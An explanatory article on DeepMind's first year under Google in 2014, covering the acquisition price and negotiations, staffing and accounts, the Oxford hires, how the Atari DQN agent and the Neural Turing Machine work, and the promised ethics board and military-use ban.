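# DeepMind in 2014: the first year inside Google

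## The sale to Google and the growth of the London company

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Its early backers included the investor Peter Thiel, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped develop Skype. Google bought the company in January 2014, when it had a few dozen researchers and had not yet released a product.

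Hassabis came to AI through games and neuroscience. He led the development of the simulation game *Theme Park* at 17, started his own games company in 1998 and began a doctorate at University College London (UCL) in 2005. There he studied the hippocampus, which supports memory and navigation. He told MIT Technology Review that he had chosen to study brain functions for which good algorithms did not yet exist (*Google's Intelligence Designer*, 2014). Legg, a New Zealander, earned his doctorate in Switzerland, according to his old university's article *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (USI, 2014). He met Hassabis at UCL. Suleyman was the company's first secretary after the founders took it over, and he joined its board a year later.

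DeepMind combined deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data, with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding results instead of showing it correct answers. In December 2013 it published a paper on a program that used both to teach itself to play Atari video games. Outsiders knew little else about the company, whose website was a single page. Several newspapers dated its founding to 2012, and some named Tallinn as a founder and left out Suleyman.

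### The negotiation and the close

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, approached DeepMind in 2013. Hassabis spent much of that year negotiating the terms, according to Hal Hodson's 2019 magazine essay *DeepMind and Google*. Hassabis wanted Google's cash flow and computing power, and wanted DeepMind to keep operating as a separate entity.

Google had made a similar purchase the year before, when it acquired DNNresearch, the company of the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and with it Hinton and several students. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, described the pitch to Hinton as an offer to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. Few universities or start-ups could match that offer, and it was directly relevant to DeepMind, whose goal was AGI.

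Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind, but reports disagree about when. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) repeated a claim from Forbes that Facebook had failed to buy the company in December 2012, while Gizmodo Australia, citing the technology news site The Information, dated the talks to the end of 2013. The later date is more plausible, since Facebook set up its deep learning group only in September 2013 and then hired Yann LeCun of New York University to run it. Analysts who spoke to the Financial Times believed that Google had offered better terms. Google's terms included an agreement to establish an ethics board.

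Before the deal closed, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, inspected the code of the Atari program. DeepMind had no product or customers for a buyer to examine, so the code was the obvious thing to check.

The sale appears to have taken effect on Friday 24 January 2014. The list of officers in Companies House's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, the company's entry in the British public register, shows that all six directors resigned that day: the three founders, Tallinn, the venture capitalist Luke Nosek and Bart Swanson, an executive who had joined the previous summer. An attorney at Google's headquarters in California, a London solicitor and a corporate director in Dublin replaced them. The technology news site Re/code reported the purchase on Sunday 26 January, and Google confirmed it.

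The founders left the board but stayed with the company. Large firms commonly fill the boards of their subsidiaries with lawyers and finance staff, and Hassabis went on running the lab until August 2026, when he gave up his day-to-day duties, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. The change of directors still affected how independent DeepMind could be. By Hodson's account, Hassabis expected to gain a rich parent without losing control, but Google's appointees had legal authority over the company from the first day. Any independence the founders kept depended on their contract with Google and on Google's willingness to leave them alone.

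### What Google paid

Google did not disclose the price, and published figures run from $400 million to $650 million. The bargaining started from a count of people. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from Sebastian Mallaby's book on DeepMind, which describes the method. Google's negotiator reckoned that the company had 30 to 40 key researchers and valued each at about $10 million:

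- 30 researchers × $10 million = $300 million
- 40 researchers × $10 million = $400 million

The founders asked for roughly double, which would be $600 million to $800 million. If the final price was $650 million, it was near the bottom of that range, and Google paid $16 million to $22 million for each researcher on its negotiator's list.

Valuing DeepMind by its staff made sense because experts in deep learning were so scarce. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told MIT Technology Review that there were only about 50 in the world, many of them still students, and that DeepMind employed about a dozen. He thought this was the main reason Google bought the company. Bengio's figure is lower than the negotiator's 30 to 40, but he was counting only deep learning specialists, and DeepMind also employed people for reinforcement learning and neuroscience.

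The published prices differ because reporters had different informants and because, at some point, somebody seems to have confused pounds with dollars. Re/code's first report, quoted in Payne (2014), *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, gave $400 million. The Information gave more than $500 million. The agency report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) combined the two into a range of $400 million to $500 million. British papers then changed their figures. The Independent's *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up DeepMind for £400m* first gave the price as $400 million, or £242 million. About three hours later the same article gave £400 million, or $650 million, which was about $250 million higher but still credited to Re/code. The Guardian also settled on £400 million and added a note that it had corrected the price.

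The higher figure, $650 million, is better supported, though it is still a press estimate. "More than $500 million" is consistent with that figure but not with $400 million, and the founders' demand for double the opening valuation also suggests a higher price.

Other dollar figures for the sale are probably the same £400 million converted at different exchange rates, since the pound fell against the dollar in the second half of 2014. In October 2014, *Google adds to DeepMind, acquiring 2 UK startups and partnering with Oxford* (Tobe, 2014) gave $643 million, or about $1.61 to the pound. The December profile of Hassabis in MIT Technology Review gave $628 million ($1.57 to the pound) in its introduction and $650 million "at the time" in its text.

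### DeepMind's place in Google

Re/code reported that DeepMind would work with Google's search organisation, called the Knowledge group. This corrected, within days, an assumption by some reporters that DeepMind would join Google's robotics companies under Andy Rubin, the head of robotics. Google had bought several such companies in 2013, including Boston Dynamics. Sterling, in *DeepMind Buy Another Google “Moonshot” Of Sorts*, quotes Re/code as reporting that Alan Eustace, a senior vice president, led Knowledge and that DeepMind would "work closely with a team led by Jeff Dean". Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Dreams Are For Search, Not Robotics* paraphrased the same report and stated that the researchers would report to Dean. Sterling's quotation is better evidence than this paraphrase, and it does not state that they would report to him.

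Hassabis received the title of vice president of engineering and, according to Edge's biographical note *Demis Hassabis*, led Google's "general AI efforts". That description distinguished his work from the deep learning already under way in California at Google Brain. That group, which included Dean, remained a separate organisation.

The two groups overlapped in method. The technology journalist Steven Levy interviewed Hassabis in January 2015, and St. Cloud State University's *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis* (2015) reproduces part of the conversation. Levy asked whether Hinton, by then a colleague at Google, had been crucial to DeepMind's work. Hassabis agreed and credited a 2006 paper of Hinton's with reviving the field of neural networks. He added that reinforcement learning, the other big thing at DeepMind, was "equally important". Google now had one deep learning group in California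 and another in London that combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. It kept both for nine years, until Google DeepMind (2023) announced their merger in April 2023.

DeepMind stayed in London after the sale. Being eight time zones away from Google's product teams suited a lab that wanted to run itself. Staying also kept DeepMind close to the British universities from which it would soon recruit.

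DeepMind seems to have done little for Google's products in 2014. Before the sale, it had listed simulations, e-commerce and games as its first commercial applications. In December 2014, according to MIT Technology Review's profile, researchers were looking for ways to use DeepMind's technology to improve existing Google products such as search. The press had seen search as the main reason for the purchase, but eleven months later this work still appeared to be exploratory. Sterling had predicted in January that Google would benefit in many ways but that the promise of AI was "probably still many years away", and the first year gave no reason to revise that prediction.

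### Staff, money and offices

Estimates of DeepMind's size at the sale range from 50 to 75 people. TheDomains' *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm Deep Mind* (2014) quotes a Re/code passage in which a source described a team of at least 50 and more than $50 million in funding. Bengio also put the staff at about 50. Cult of Mac's *Google Acquires Artificial Intelligence Company DeepMind For $500 Million* gave a figure of around 75 for December 2013. "At least 50" is consistent with 75, and DeepMind was recruiting aggressively, so it could have outgrown an outsider's estimate.

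DeepMind's annual accounts are firmer ground.

| Item in the accounts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash at the end of 2013 | about £32.0 million |
| Administrative expenses, 2014 | £38.2 million |
| Administrative expenses, 2015 | £54.2 million |

DeepMind was not about to run out of money when it sold. Its cash would have covered about ten months of spending at the 2014 rate, and longer at the slower rate expected of an independent start-up. That cash, £32.0 million, was worth about $52 million at the time, nearly all that Re/code's source thought the company had ever raised. Either the total raised was well above $50 million or much of it had arrived recently. The filing history at Companies House gives some support to the second explanation, since it shows that DeepMind issued new shares four times in 2013, the last time on 2 December, less than eight weeks before the sale.

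The founders could not have paid for the growth that followed on their own. DeepMind's administrative expenses rose by £16.0 million, or 42 per cent, between 2014 and 2015. These expenses usually include rent, equipment and services as well as pay, so they reflect the size of the whole operation and are only a rough guide to the number of staff. They totalled £92.4 million over the two years, less than a quarter of the £400 million that Google reportedly paid for the company.

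The public register is a poor guide to where these people worked. On the day of the sale, a firm belonging to the solicitors Taylor Wessing took over as company secretary. Its address, 5 New Street Square in the City of London, became DeepMind's registered office. Earlier filings list the fourth floor of 55–56 Russell Square, in Bloomsbury, a short walk from UCL. This was the registered office until August 2012, and the company kept its statutory registers available for inspection there until September 2013. It is the most likely location of the start-up's own office in those years.

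### The Oxford partnership

The largest single addition to DeepMind's staff in 2014 came from the University of Oxford. On 23 October, Hassabis announced on Google's European blog that DeepMind had hired all seven founders of two young companies with roots in the university (*Teaming up with Oxford University on Artificial Intelligence*, 2014).

Four of them, Nando de Freitas, Phil Blunsom, Edward Grefenstette and Karl Moritz Hermann, had started Dark Blue Labs earlier that year to make computers understand ordinary language. The other three, Andrew Zisserman, Karen Simonyan and Max Jaderberg, had founded Vision Factory, which worked on recognising objects, actions and text in images. Simonyan and Zisserman had just built one of the winning systems in the 2014 ImageNet competition, the leading contest in image recognition. Both subjects had obvious uses at Google, and Hassabis wrote that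 the language team would help machines understand what users say to them.

DeepMind also took on three Oxford doctoral students, Misha Denil, Nal Kalchbrenner and Ziyu Wang, according to the university's announcement. They brought the number of recruits to ten. Neither side published the price of the two companies. The Financial Times estimated it at $50 million, as Tobe reported, and Global Venturing's *Oxford spin-outs in deep thought* put it in the tens of millions of pounds. By the newspaper's estimate, Google paid about $7 million for each founder, or $5 million for each of the ten recruits. Google's negotiator had opened at $10 million for each of DeepMind's researchers. The estimated price was not far short of what DeepMind spent on administration in all of 2014.

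In return, Google promised Oxford a seven-figure gift, which the departments of computer science and engineering science would split. It also promised student internships and joint lectures and workshops. A seven-figure sum is less than £10 million, under a third of the estimated price of the start-ups.

The arrangement partly answered a complaint academics were already making when Google bought DeepMind in January, that rich companies were taking too many researchers out of universities. Bengio, who had stayed at his university, expected industry to run out of recruits and planned to increase his own graduate students from four to 15. At Oxford, the three professors, de Freitas, Blunsom and Zisserman, kept joint appointments and still spent part of their time at the university, while Grefenstette and Hermann left for DeepMind full-time. Even a joint post could take someone away from teaching,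 and Blunsom remained on leave from his position as computer science tutor at St Hugh's College.

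## The research: the Atari agent and the Neural Turing Machine

In its first year under Google, DeepMind extended the Atari program whose code Dean had inspected before the sale. It also published a paper on the Neural Turing Machine (NTM), a neural network with a separate memory.

### How the Atari agent learns

A reinforcement learning program, called an agent, adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. DeepMind's agent received only the pixels on the screen, changes in the score, a signal when a game ended and the set of possible joystick moves. The main difficulty is that a move may earn its points thousands of frames later.

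Q-learning, a method from the late 1980s, deals with delay by estimating a value, Q, for every move on every screen. Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it makes that move and plays as well as possible afterwards. Distant rewards count for less: with a discount of 0.99 per step, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. The agent corrects each estimate by looking one screen ahead:

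target = reward + discount × highest estimated value on the next screen

Suppose a move earns a reward of 1 and the best move on the next screen has an estimated value of 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the agent currently values the first move at 10, its estimate is 0.9 below the target, so it raises the estimate a little. Over many such updates, the agent also raises its estimates for the earlier moves that made the points possible.

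There are far too many possible screens to keep a table of values, so DeepMind used a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), to estimate the values. It takes the last four frames, reduced to greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one value for each available move. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between target and estimate. The agent usually makes the move with the highest value, but it sometimes moves at random to look for better moves.

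In one sequence from Pong, the ball was approaching the agent's paddle. The value of moving up stayed near 0.7, while the value of moving down fell to −0.9, because the agent would have missed the ball and lost a point by moving down.

### Replay and the target network

Researchers had known since the 1990s that Q-learning's value estimates could grow out of control when a neural network produced them. The backgammon program TD-Gammon had succeeded with a similar method, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Most of the field turned to simpler linear models, which had better mathematical guarantees.

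In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues made deep learning work with reinforcement learning by using experience replay, a technique from 1993. The agent stores each experience as a record of the screen, the move, the reward and the next screen. It keeps the latest million records and trains on random batches of 32.

Without replay, the network would learn from long runs of nearly identical frames. It could also get caught in a feedback loop, because an agent that starts to prefer moving left collects most of its new data from the left of the screen. Replay trains the network on random batches that mix old and new behaviour, and lets the agent learn from the same experience many times.

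DeepMind later added a separate target network, a frozen copy of the main network that was used to compute targets and refreshed at fixed intervals. In the 2013 version, one network supplied both the estimate and the target, so an update could move both. In the example above, raising the estimate towards 10.9 might also raise the value of the next screen from 10 to 10.5, because the two screens look alike. The target would then be about 11.4, and further updates towards it could raise it again.

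### From seven games to 49

In the 2013 experiments, DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. It averaged 168 points on Breakout against the expert's 31, 470 on Enduro against 368, and 20 on Pong against −3. It was far behind on games that needed longer plans, scoring 1,705 on Seaquest against 28,010. Mnih and colleagues described its Beam Rider result as close to human performance, though it scored 4,092, only a little over half of the expert's 7,456.

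DeepMind's researchers used the same settings for every game, with one exception. The agent normally acted on every fourth frame, but at that rate it couldn't see the blinking lasers in Space Invaders, so it acted on every third frame in that game.

DeepMind submitted a much larger study, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, to the journal Nature on 10 July 2014, less than six months after the sale. Nature published it on 26 February 2015.

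| | 2013 paper | Nature paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 7 | 49 |
| Training per game | 10 million frames | 50 million frames |
| Convolutional (image-processing) layers | 2 | 3 |
| Experience replay | yes | yes |
| Separate target network | no | yes |
| Human comparison | expert player | professional games tester |

Fifty million frames amounted to about 38 days of play on each game, since the agent received only one frame in four. Over all 49 games, the final training runs used 35 times as many frames as the runs of 2013. Hassabis had wanted Google's computing power for work on this scale, but computing was still limited after the sale. The team chose its settings by an informal search on five games, explaining that a systematic search would have required too much computation. It then trained a new network on each game with the same settings, so the other 44 games were a fair test of whether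 the method was general.

The human tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, without sound. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula that put the agent and the tester on one scale:

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play counts as 0 per cent and the human tester's score as 100 per cent. DQN scored more than 75 per cent on 29 of the 49 games, and it beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43. The title's "human-level" fairly describes DQN's play on those 29 games if three-quarters of one tester's score is enough.

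Breakout was among the agent's best games. The agent learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and destroyed bricks without further help. It averaged 401.2 points against the tester's 31.8, according to the web summary *Nature DQN*.

DeepMind also removed components to find out which ones mattered. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, gives the rounded scores:

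| Game | Linear model | Deep network alone | With target network only | With replay only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

These runs lasted only 10 million frames, which helps explain why the full system scored 317 on Breakout here rather than 401.2. The linear model scored only 3 points on Breakout even with both replay and a target network, and the deep network without either technique did no better. Success depended on combining the deep network with the stabilising techniques. Used alone, replay helped more than the target network on every game except Seaquest.

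There is evidence that the mammalian hippocampus replays recent experience in compressed form during rest, and the team suggested that this might serve a similar purpose to the agent's replay. Hassabis, a co-author, had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate.

DQN's clearest failure was Montezuma's Revenge, on which it scored zero. The player explores rooms full of traps and may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. An agent that explores by making random moves almost never completes such a sequence, and without rewards it cannot learn which moves are better.

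In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) described a DeepMind agent that passed the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. The agent also earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames. The researchers acknowledged that the baseline might underestimate what people can do, and the same caution applies to the Nature results.

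### A neural network with a memory

DQN chose each action using only the last four frames of the game. Recurrent neural networks can carry information for longer, because part of their output at each step becomes input at the next. The standard recurrent network in 2014 was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has gates that control what it stores. But an LSTM stores information in the same units that do its computing, so adding storage means building a larger network with many more connections to train.

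*Neural Turing Machines*, by Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, appeared on 20 October 2014. It describes a neural network whose memory is separate from its computation. The title refers to Alan Turing's theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

An NTM has a controller and a memory. The controller is a neural network, which can be an LSTM, and works like a computer's processor. The memory is a matrix, or table of numbers. In the experiments it had 128 rows, called locations, with 20 numbers in each. Adding rows enlarges the memory without adding parameters to train.

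A normal computer reads from one address at a time. That would not work here, because the usual way to train a neural network is gradient descent, which needs to know how a slight change in each setting would affect the error. Choosing one address or another is an all-or-nothing step with no slight changes in it. The NTM therefore reads from every location at once, in different proportions. Each location i gets a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, the weights add up to 1, and the result is a weighted average of the rows M(i):

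read result = w(1) × M(1) + w(2) × M(2) + … + w(128) × M(128)

When one weight is close to 1, this is almost the same as reading a single address.

Writing uses weights in the same way and takes two steps. The NTM first erases, multiplying each stored number by (1 − weight × erase value), and then adds the new value multiplied by the weight. Suppose a location holds 0.8, the erase value is 1 and the new value is 0.5. At a weight of 1, 0.5 replaces the old number. At a weight of 0.5, erasing leaves 0.4 and adding contributes 0.25, so the location then holds 0.65, a mixture of old and new.

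### Finding the right location

The NTM can choose its weights by content. The controller produces a key, a list of numbers resembling the item it needs, and the NTM measures how similar each memory row is to that key. It multiplies each similarity by a sharpness setting, takes the exponential, and divides each result by their sum so that the weights add up to 1.

If a memory has three locations with similarities of 1, 0 and 0, and the sharpness is 2, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39. Dividing by that total gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The read result would come mostly from the first location, with some of the other two locations' contents mixed in. A sharpness of 5 would raise the first weight to about 0.99.

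The NTM can also choose rows of memory by location, which helps when their content is not a useful guide. A program that multiplies x by y, for example, has to find both numbers whatever their values, so it needs their locations. To choose by location, the NTM takes the weights it has just found by content, its weights from the previous step or a blend of the two, and shifts them along the memory. A shift of one place moves the focus to the next row, so the NTM can work through a list in order.

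The shifts can also be blurred. A shift that goes mostly to the intended row but partly to its neighbours might turn a single sharp weight into 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and after many steps the weights would no longer be concentrated on one row. The NTM corrects this by raising the weights to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1. Squaring and rescaling these three weights brings the middle one back up to 0.97.

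### The five tasks

Graves and colleagues tested the NTM on five small problems and compared it with an LSTM on its own. In the copy task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit patterns and then had to reproduce it from memory. The team trained the networks on sequences of one to 20 patterns, then tested them on sequences of up to 120 without further training.

The NTM copied sequences of length 10, 20, 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. At length 120, six times the longest training sequence, it made a few small errors and one large one, when it repeated a pattern and put everything after it one place late. The LSTM was almost perfect up to length 20 but failed beyond that, even though it had about 1.35 million adjustable parameters and the smaller of the two NTMs had about 17,000.

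The difference came from the method each had learned. Records of the memory showed that the NTM wrote each pattern to the next location, then returned to the start and read the patterns back in order. A human programmer would copy a list in much the same way, and the procedure works for any length that fits in the memory. When a sequence needed more than 128 locations, the NTM wrapped around and overwrote its earlier entries.

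The results on the other four tasks were more mixed:

- **Repeat copy.** The network had to copy a sequence a given number of times and then signal the end. Both systems learned this for up to ten repeats. The NTM could handle longer sequences and keep repeating past ten, but it lost count and signalled the end at the wrong times. The LSTM failed both extensions.
- **Associative recall.** After a list of items, the network received one of them and had to return the next. The NTM learned this within about 30,000 training episodes, while the LSTM had not fully learned it after a million. The version with a simple, non-recurrent controller was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest in training.
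- **Dynamic N-grams.** The network had to predict the next bit in a sequence whose hidden probabilities changed with every trial. The NTM did slightly better than the LSTM but did not reach the best possible score.
- **Priority sort.** From 20 patterns, each with a priority rating, the network had to output the top 16 in order. The NTM clearly beat the LSTM, though with the simple controller it needed eight sets of read and write operations running in parallel to do its best.

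The copy and recall results are good evidence that a network can learn a short procedure from examples and apply it beyond the range of its training. They are little evidence of practical use, since all five tasks used random bits, and Graves and colleagues called the experiments preliminary. The NTM was also hard to train, and programmers who rebuilt it often found that learning stalled or became unstable. Because every read and write involved every location, a larger memory made each step slower.

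### Memory Networks and later work

Facebook researchers developed a similar idea at the same time. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), which appeared on 15 October, five days before the NTM paper, described a system that answered questions by consulting a long-term memory. A blogger compared the papers in *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015* (2016) and concluded that the two teams had worked independently, and the dates make any other explanation unlikely.

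The Facebook system was closer to an application, since it answered questions in text and its memory could be far larger than 128 locations. But its first version needed more help in training, in the form of labels showing which memories were relevant to each question, according to *Working Memory Networks* (2018). A 2015 version removed that requirement by spreading its attention over all the memories, much as the NTM did.

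In 2016 DeepMind published a successor to the Neural Turing Machine, the differentiable neural computer, in Nature. It tracked which memory locations were free and the order in which it had filled them, and it could answer questions about routes on the London Underground. Neither system became a standard tool.

Soft lookup by content lasted much better than writable memory. DeepMind did not invent it; Bengio and two colleagues had used it for machine translation a month before the NTM paper, which cites their work. In 2017 Google researchers made it the central operation of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer compares a query with stored items, turns the similarities into weights and takes a weighted average, as the NTM does when it reads, but the basic transformer has no separate memory to erase and rewrite.

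*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, December 2014) described a 12-layer network trained on human games of Go. The network predicted the expert's move in 55 per cent of positions and, without searching ahead, won 97 per cent of its games against the program GnuGo. Ilya Sutskever of Google Brain worked on the paper with Aja Huang and David Silver of DeepMind, who later built the Go program AlphaGo.

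## The ethics board promised in the sale

During the 2013 negotiations, DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board, with members from outside the company, to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. They also asked for a ban on its military use. Sellers of technology companies rarely request either, and Google agreed to both. The ban was a separate term of the sale, so it applied whether or not the board ever met.

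Suleyman reasoned that AGI would affect far more people than Google's shareholders, and that one company should not decide alone what to do with it. An ordinary subsidiary cannot prevent this, because its owner appoints the directors, and they can hand over whatever the subsidiary invents. Outside members on a board with real powers could refuse to hand it over.

According to Mallaby's book, Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, objected that this structure reduced Google's control over what it was buying. His objection was reasonable, since Google was about to spend several hundred million dollars on researchers and the rights to anything they produced, and those rights were worth less if a board could block their use. But Facebook also wanted DeepMind, and DeepMind's best program played Atari games, so Google could accept limits on its control of AGI without losing anything it could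 already sell.

### A board still in formation

The Information reported the plan for an ethics board on 26 January 2014, the day news of the sale broke. According to the report, DeepMind had pushed for the board, which would devise rules for how Google could use the technology. Google refused to comment on the board, so early coverage rested largely on one leak.

Other writers described the board's job differently. Ars Technica, quoted in Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*, said the board would have the power to determine how Google could apply AI research. Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* described a review board that would oversee the safety of developing the technology. Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, favored a more limited, advisory role. In a comment to Re/code, reproduced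 in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, he said an ethics board should merely raise issues that software designers might not consider.

Lin also wondered what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) noted that Boston Dynamics, one of Google's new robotics companies, held contracts with the US military. They asked whether the purchase of DeepMind was connected to the robotics purchases, or whether Google simply wanted a better search engine. They could not tell whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity. Announcing the military ban would have partly answered their questions, but Google did not announce it.

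In December 2014, MIT Technology Review reported in a profile of Hassabis that he was still putting the board together, so that Google could think about what might go wrong with advanced AI. 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reproduced the passage. Hassabis said, laughing, that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, but added that it was "on the first rungs of the ladder". The magazine took the board as a strong sign that he expected rapid progress.

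Hassabis told Levy more the following month, in the interview for the online magazine Backchannel. He confirmed that the board was part of the acquisition agreement and called it an independent advisory committee. He first said that the group was just being formed and had done nothing yet. When Levy asked again whether it was in place, Hassabis said it was, but that he could not say who was on it. He said only that it included leading professors in computation, neuroscience and machine learning.

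Both answers could be true if DeepMind had recruited members who had not yet started work. Together with the December profile, they make it very unlikely that a working board existed at the end of 2014, eleven months after the sale. Google was contractually required to create one, and some people had probably agreed to serve.

### What the board could do

Accounts of the board's powers range from giving advice to controlling any AGI that DeepMind built.

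| Account | Who gave it | Power | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 2014 | anonymous informants | set rules for Google's use of the technology | not stated |
| Hassabis to Levy, 2015 | named, on the record | advise | included professors from three fields |
| *DeepMind and Google*, 2019 | two anonymous sources | control AGI, whenever it arrived | all three founders; others secret |
| Suleyman's account | named, on the record | last say on deployment | included outsiders |
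| Mallaby, 2026 | named author | oversight by committee | founders and outsiders |

The most detailed claim is in *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's essay for The Economist's magazine 1843. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London had drawn it up. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. The same person said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing and was more than a cosmetic concession. A second source, close to both companies, said all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board.

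Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the company, but the account of the board's legal powers depends on only one of them. Hassabis refused several requests for an interview, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. It said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days", without confirming or denying the story. It is plausible that a contract existed, since Hassabis had already told Levy that the board was a term of the acquisition, but less certain that it was as strong as reported.

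Hassabis and Suleyman, both speaking on the record, differ on the most important point, whether the board would have the last say on deployment or only give advice that Google could ignore. Their descriptions could both be accurate if the board was to advise on ordinary research and take control only when DeepMind built an AGI. That arrangement would also fit Hodson's account.

Such an arrangement would have left Google free to do a great deal. None of DeepMind's programs in 2014 was an AGI, and if Google got to decide when one was, it could postpone the board's authority indefinitely. The agreement, as Hodson described it, also didn't protect the rest of DeepMind. In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, which had promised in 2016 that it would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It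 told Hodson that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

The contract was also weak on enforcement. After the sale Google owned DeepMind and chose its directors, so it controlled both parties to the contract and could probably rewrite it. The founders could have prevented this by signing in their own names or by giving the ethics board's members a right to go to court, but no published account shows that they did either.

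The founders' seats on the board gave them influence but made the board less independent, because they were Google employees and would receive part of their money from the sale only if they stayed. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at about £100 million and, citing a source close to the company, reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had pushed back the founders' payment dates by two years. Outside members without such ties would have found it easier to oppose Google, which made it more important to know who they were.

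### The dispute over secrecy

Journalists and academics wanted to know who sat on the board, what it was responsible for and what it discussed. In January 2017, three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that neither Google nor DeepMind had disclosed the board's members or its work.

Hassabis had given Levy two reasons for withholding the names: the board was at an early stage, when DeepMind's programs were only playing games such as Pong, and its members needed time to learn the technical details. He would say only that DeepMind might eventually publish the names. At a London conference in June 2015, according to The Wall Street Journal, Suleyman told a questioner who wanted more openness that he completely agreed and had said the same to Page.

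In the spring of 2016, Hassabis said in MIT Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* that the board members' names would probably come out "shortly". The article described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, which did not obviously include the professors of neuroscience and machine learning he had mentioned to Levy. The membership may have changed, or each article may have described part of the same group. Nobody outside could check without the names, which were still secret when Hodson wrote in 2019.

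Hassabis's argument for keeping the board's members secret because the work was at an early stage is weak. If the board had only Atari-playing programs to discuss, naming its members would have revealed no secrets. A better reason for confidentiality is that publicity exposes members to pressure. In March 2019 Google named the eight members of a separate external advisory council on AI. Employees objected to one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Google dissolved the council within about ten days.

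But DeepMind had already run a public panel for its health work. Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology, and their names were published. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. They said that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind had "no recollection" of the incident. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it by saying that members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality. The ethics board reportedly had strong powers, but its membership was not public.

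Some researchers saw no need for any board in 2014. One told Re/code anonymously that the board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that the field was "a hell of a long way" from having to worry about the ethics of AI. Hassabis agreed that there was no present danger, telling MIT Technology Review in 2016 that DeepMind was "nowhere near anything we would be worried about" and that the board was mostly a way of getting everyone up to speed. But he wanted it ready years before it had a decision to make. That was reasonable, since people who must judge a new technology need time to understand it. The sceptics' argument was also weaker for military uses, because armed drones were already in service.

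Hassabis was also trying to arrange an outside board that several technology companies would share. In September 2016 DeepMind, Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. The partnership publishes its list of members but cannot stop any of them from using a technology.

### What became of the board

The ethics board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and reached no conclusions. That December Musk helped found OpenAI, a competing laboratory. After that, DeepMind could hardly discuss its plans frankly with him. Hassabis still spoke of an internal board in 2016, so some version seems to have continued after the meeting, but no decision by it has become public.

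The founders also sought protection through the company's structure. They spent years negotiating with Google for more independence and considered, among other ideas, a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Their bargaining position weakened as DeepMind's annual loss, which Google had to cover, rose from £282 million in 2017 to £477 million in 2019.

The talks failed. Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that they were over, The Wall Street Journal reported the following month. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work, although in 2013 the founders had asked for outsiders who could restrain Google.

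### The ban on military use

Hassabis told Levy that the acquisition terms barred Google from using any DeepMind technology for military or intelligence purposes. Neither company has published the clause, and his description is the main evidence for it. Transformer, an AI news site, also relied on Hassabis for the terms when it published a former DeepMind researcher's account in 2026.

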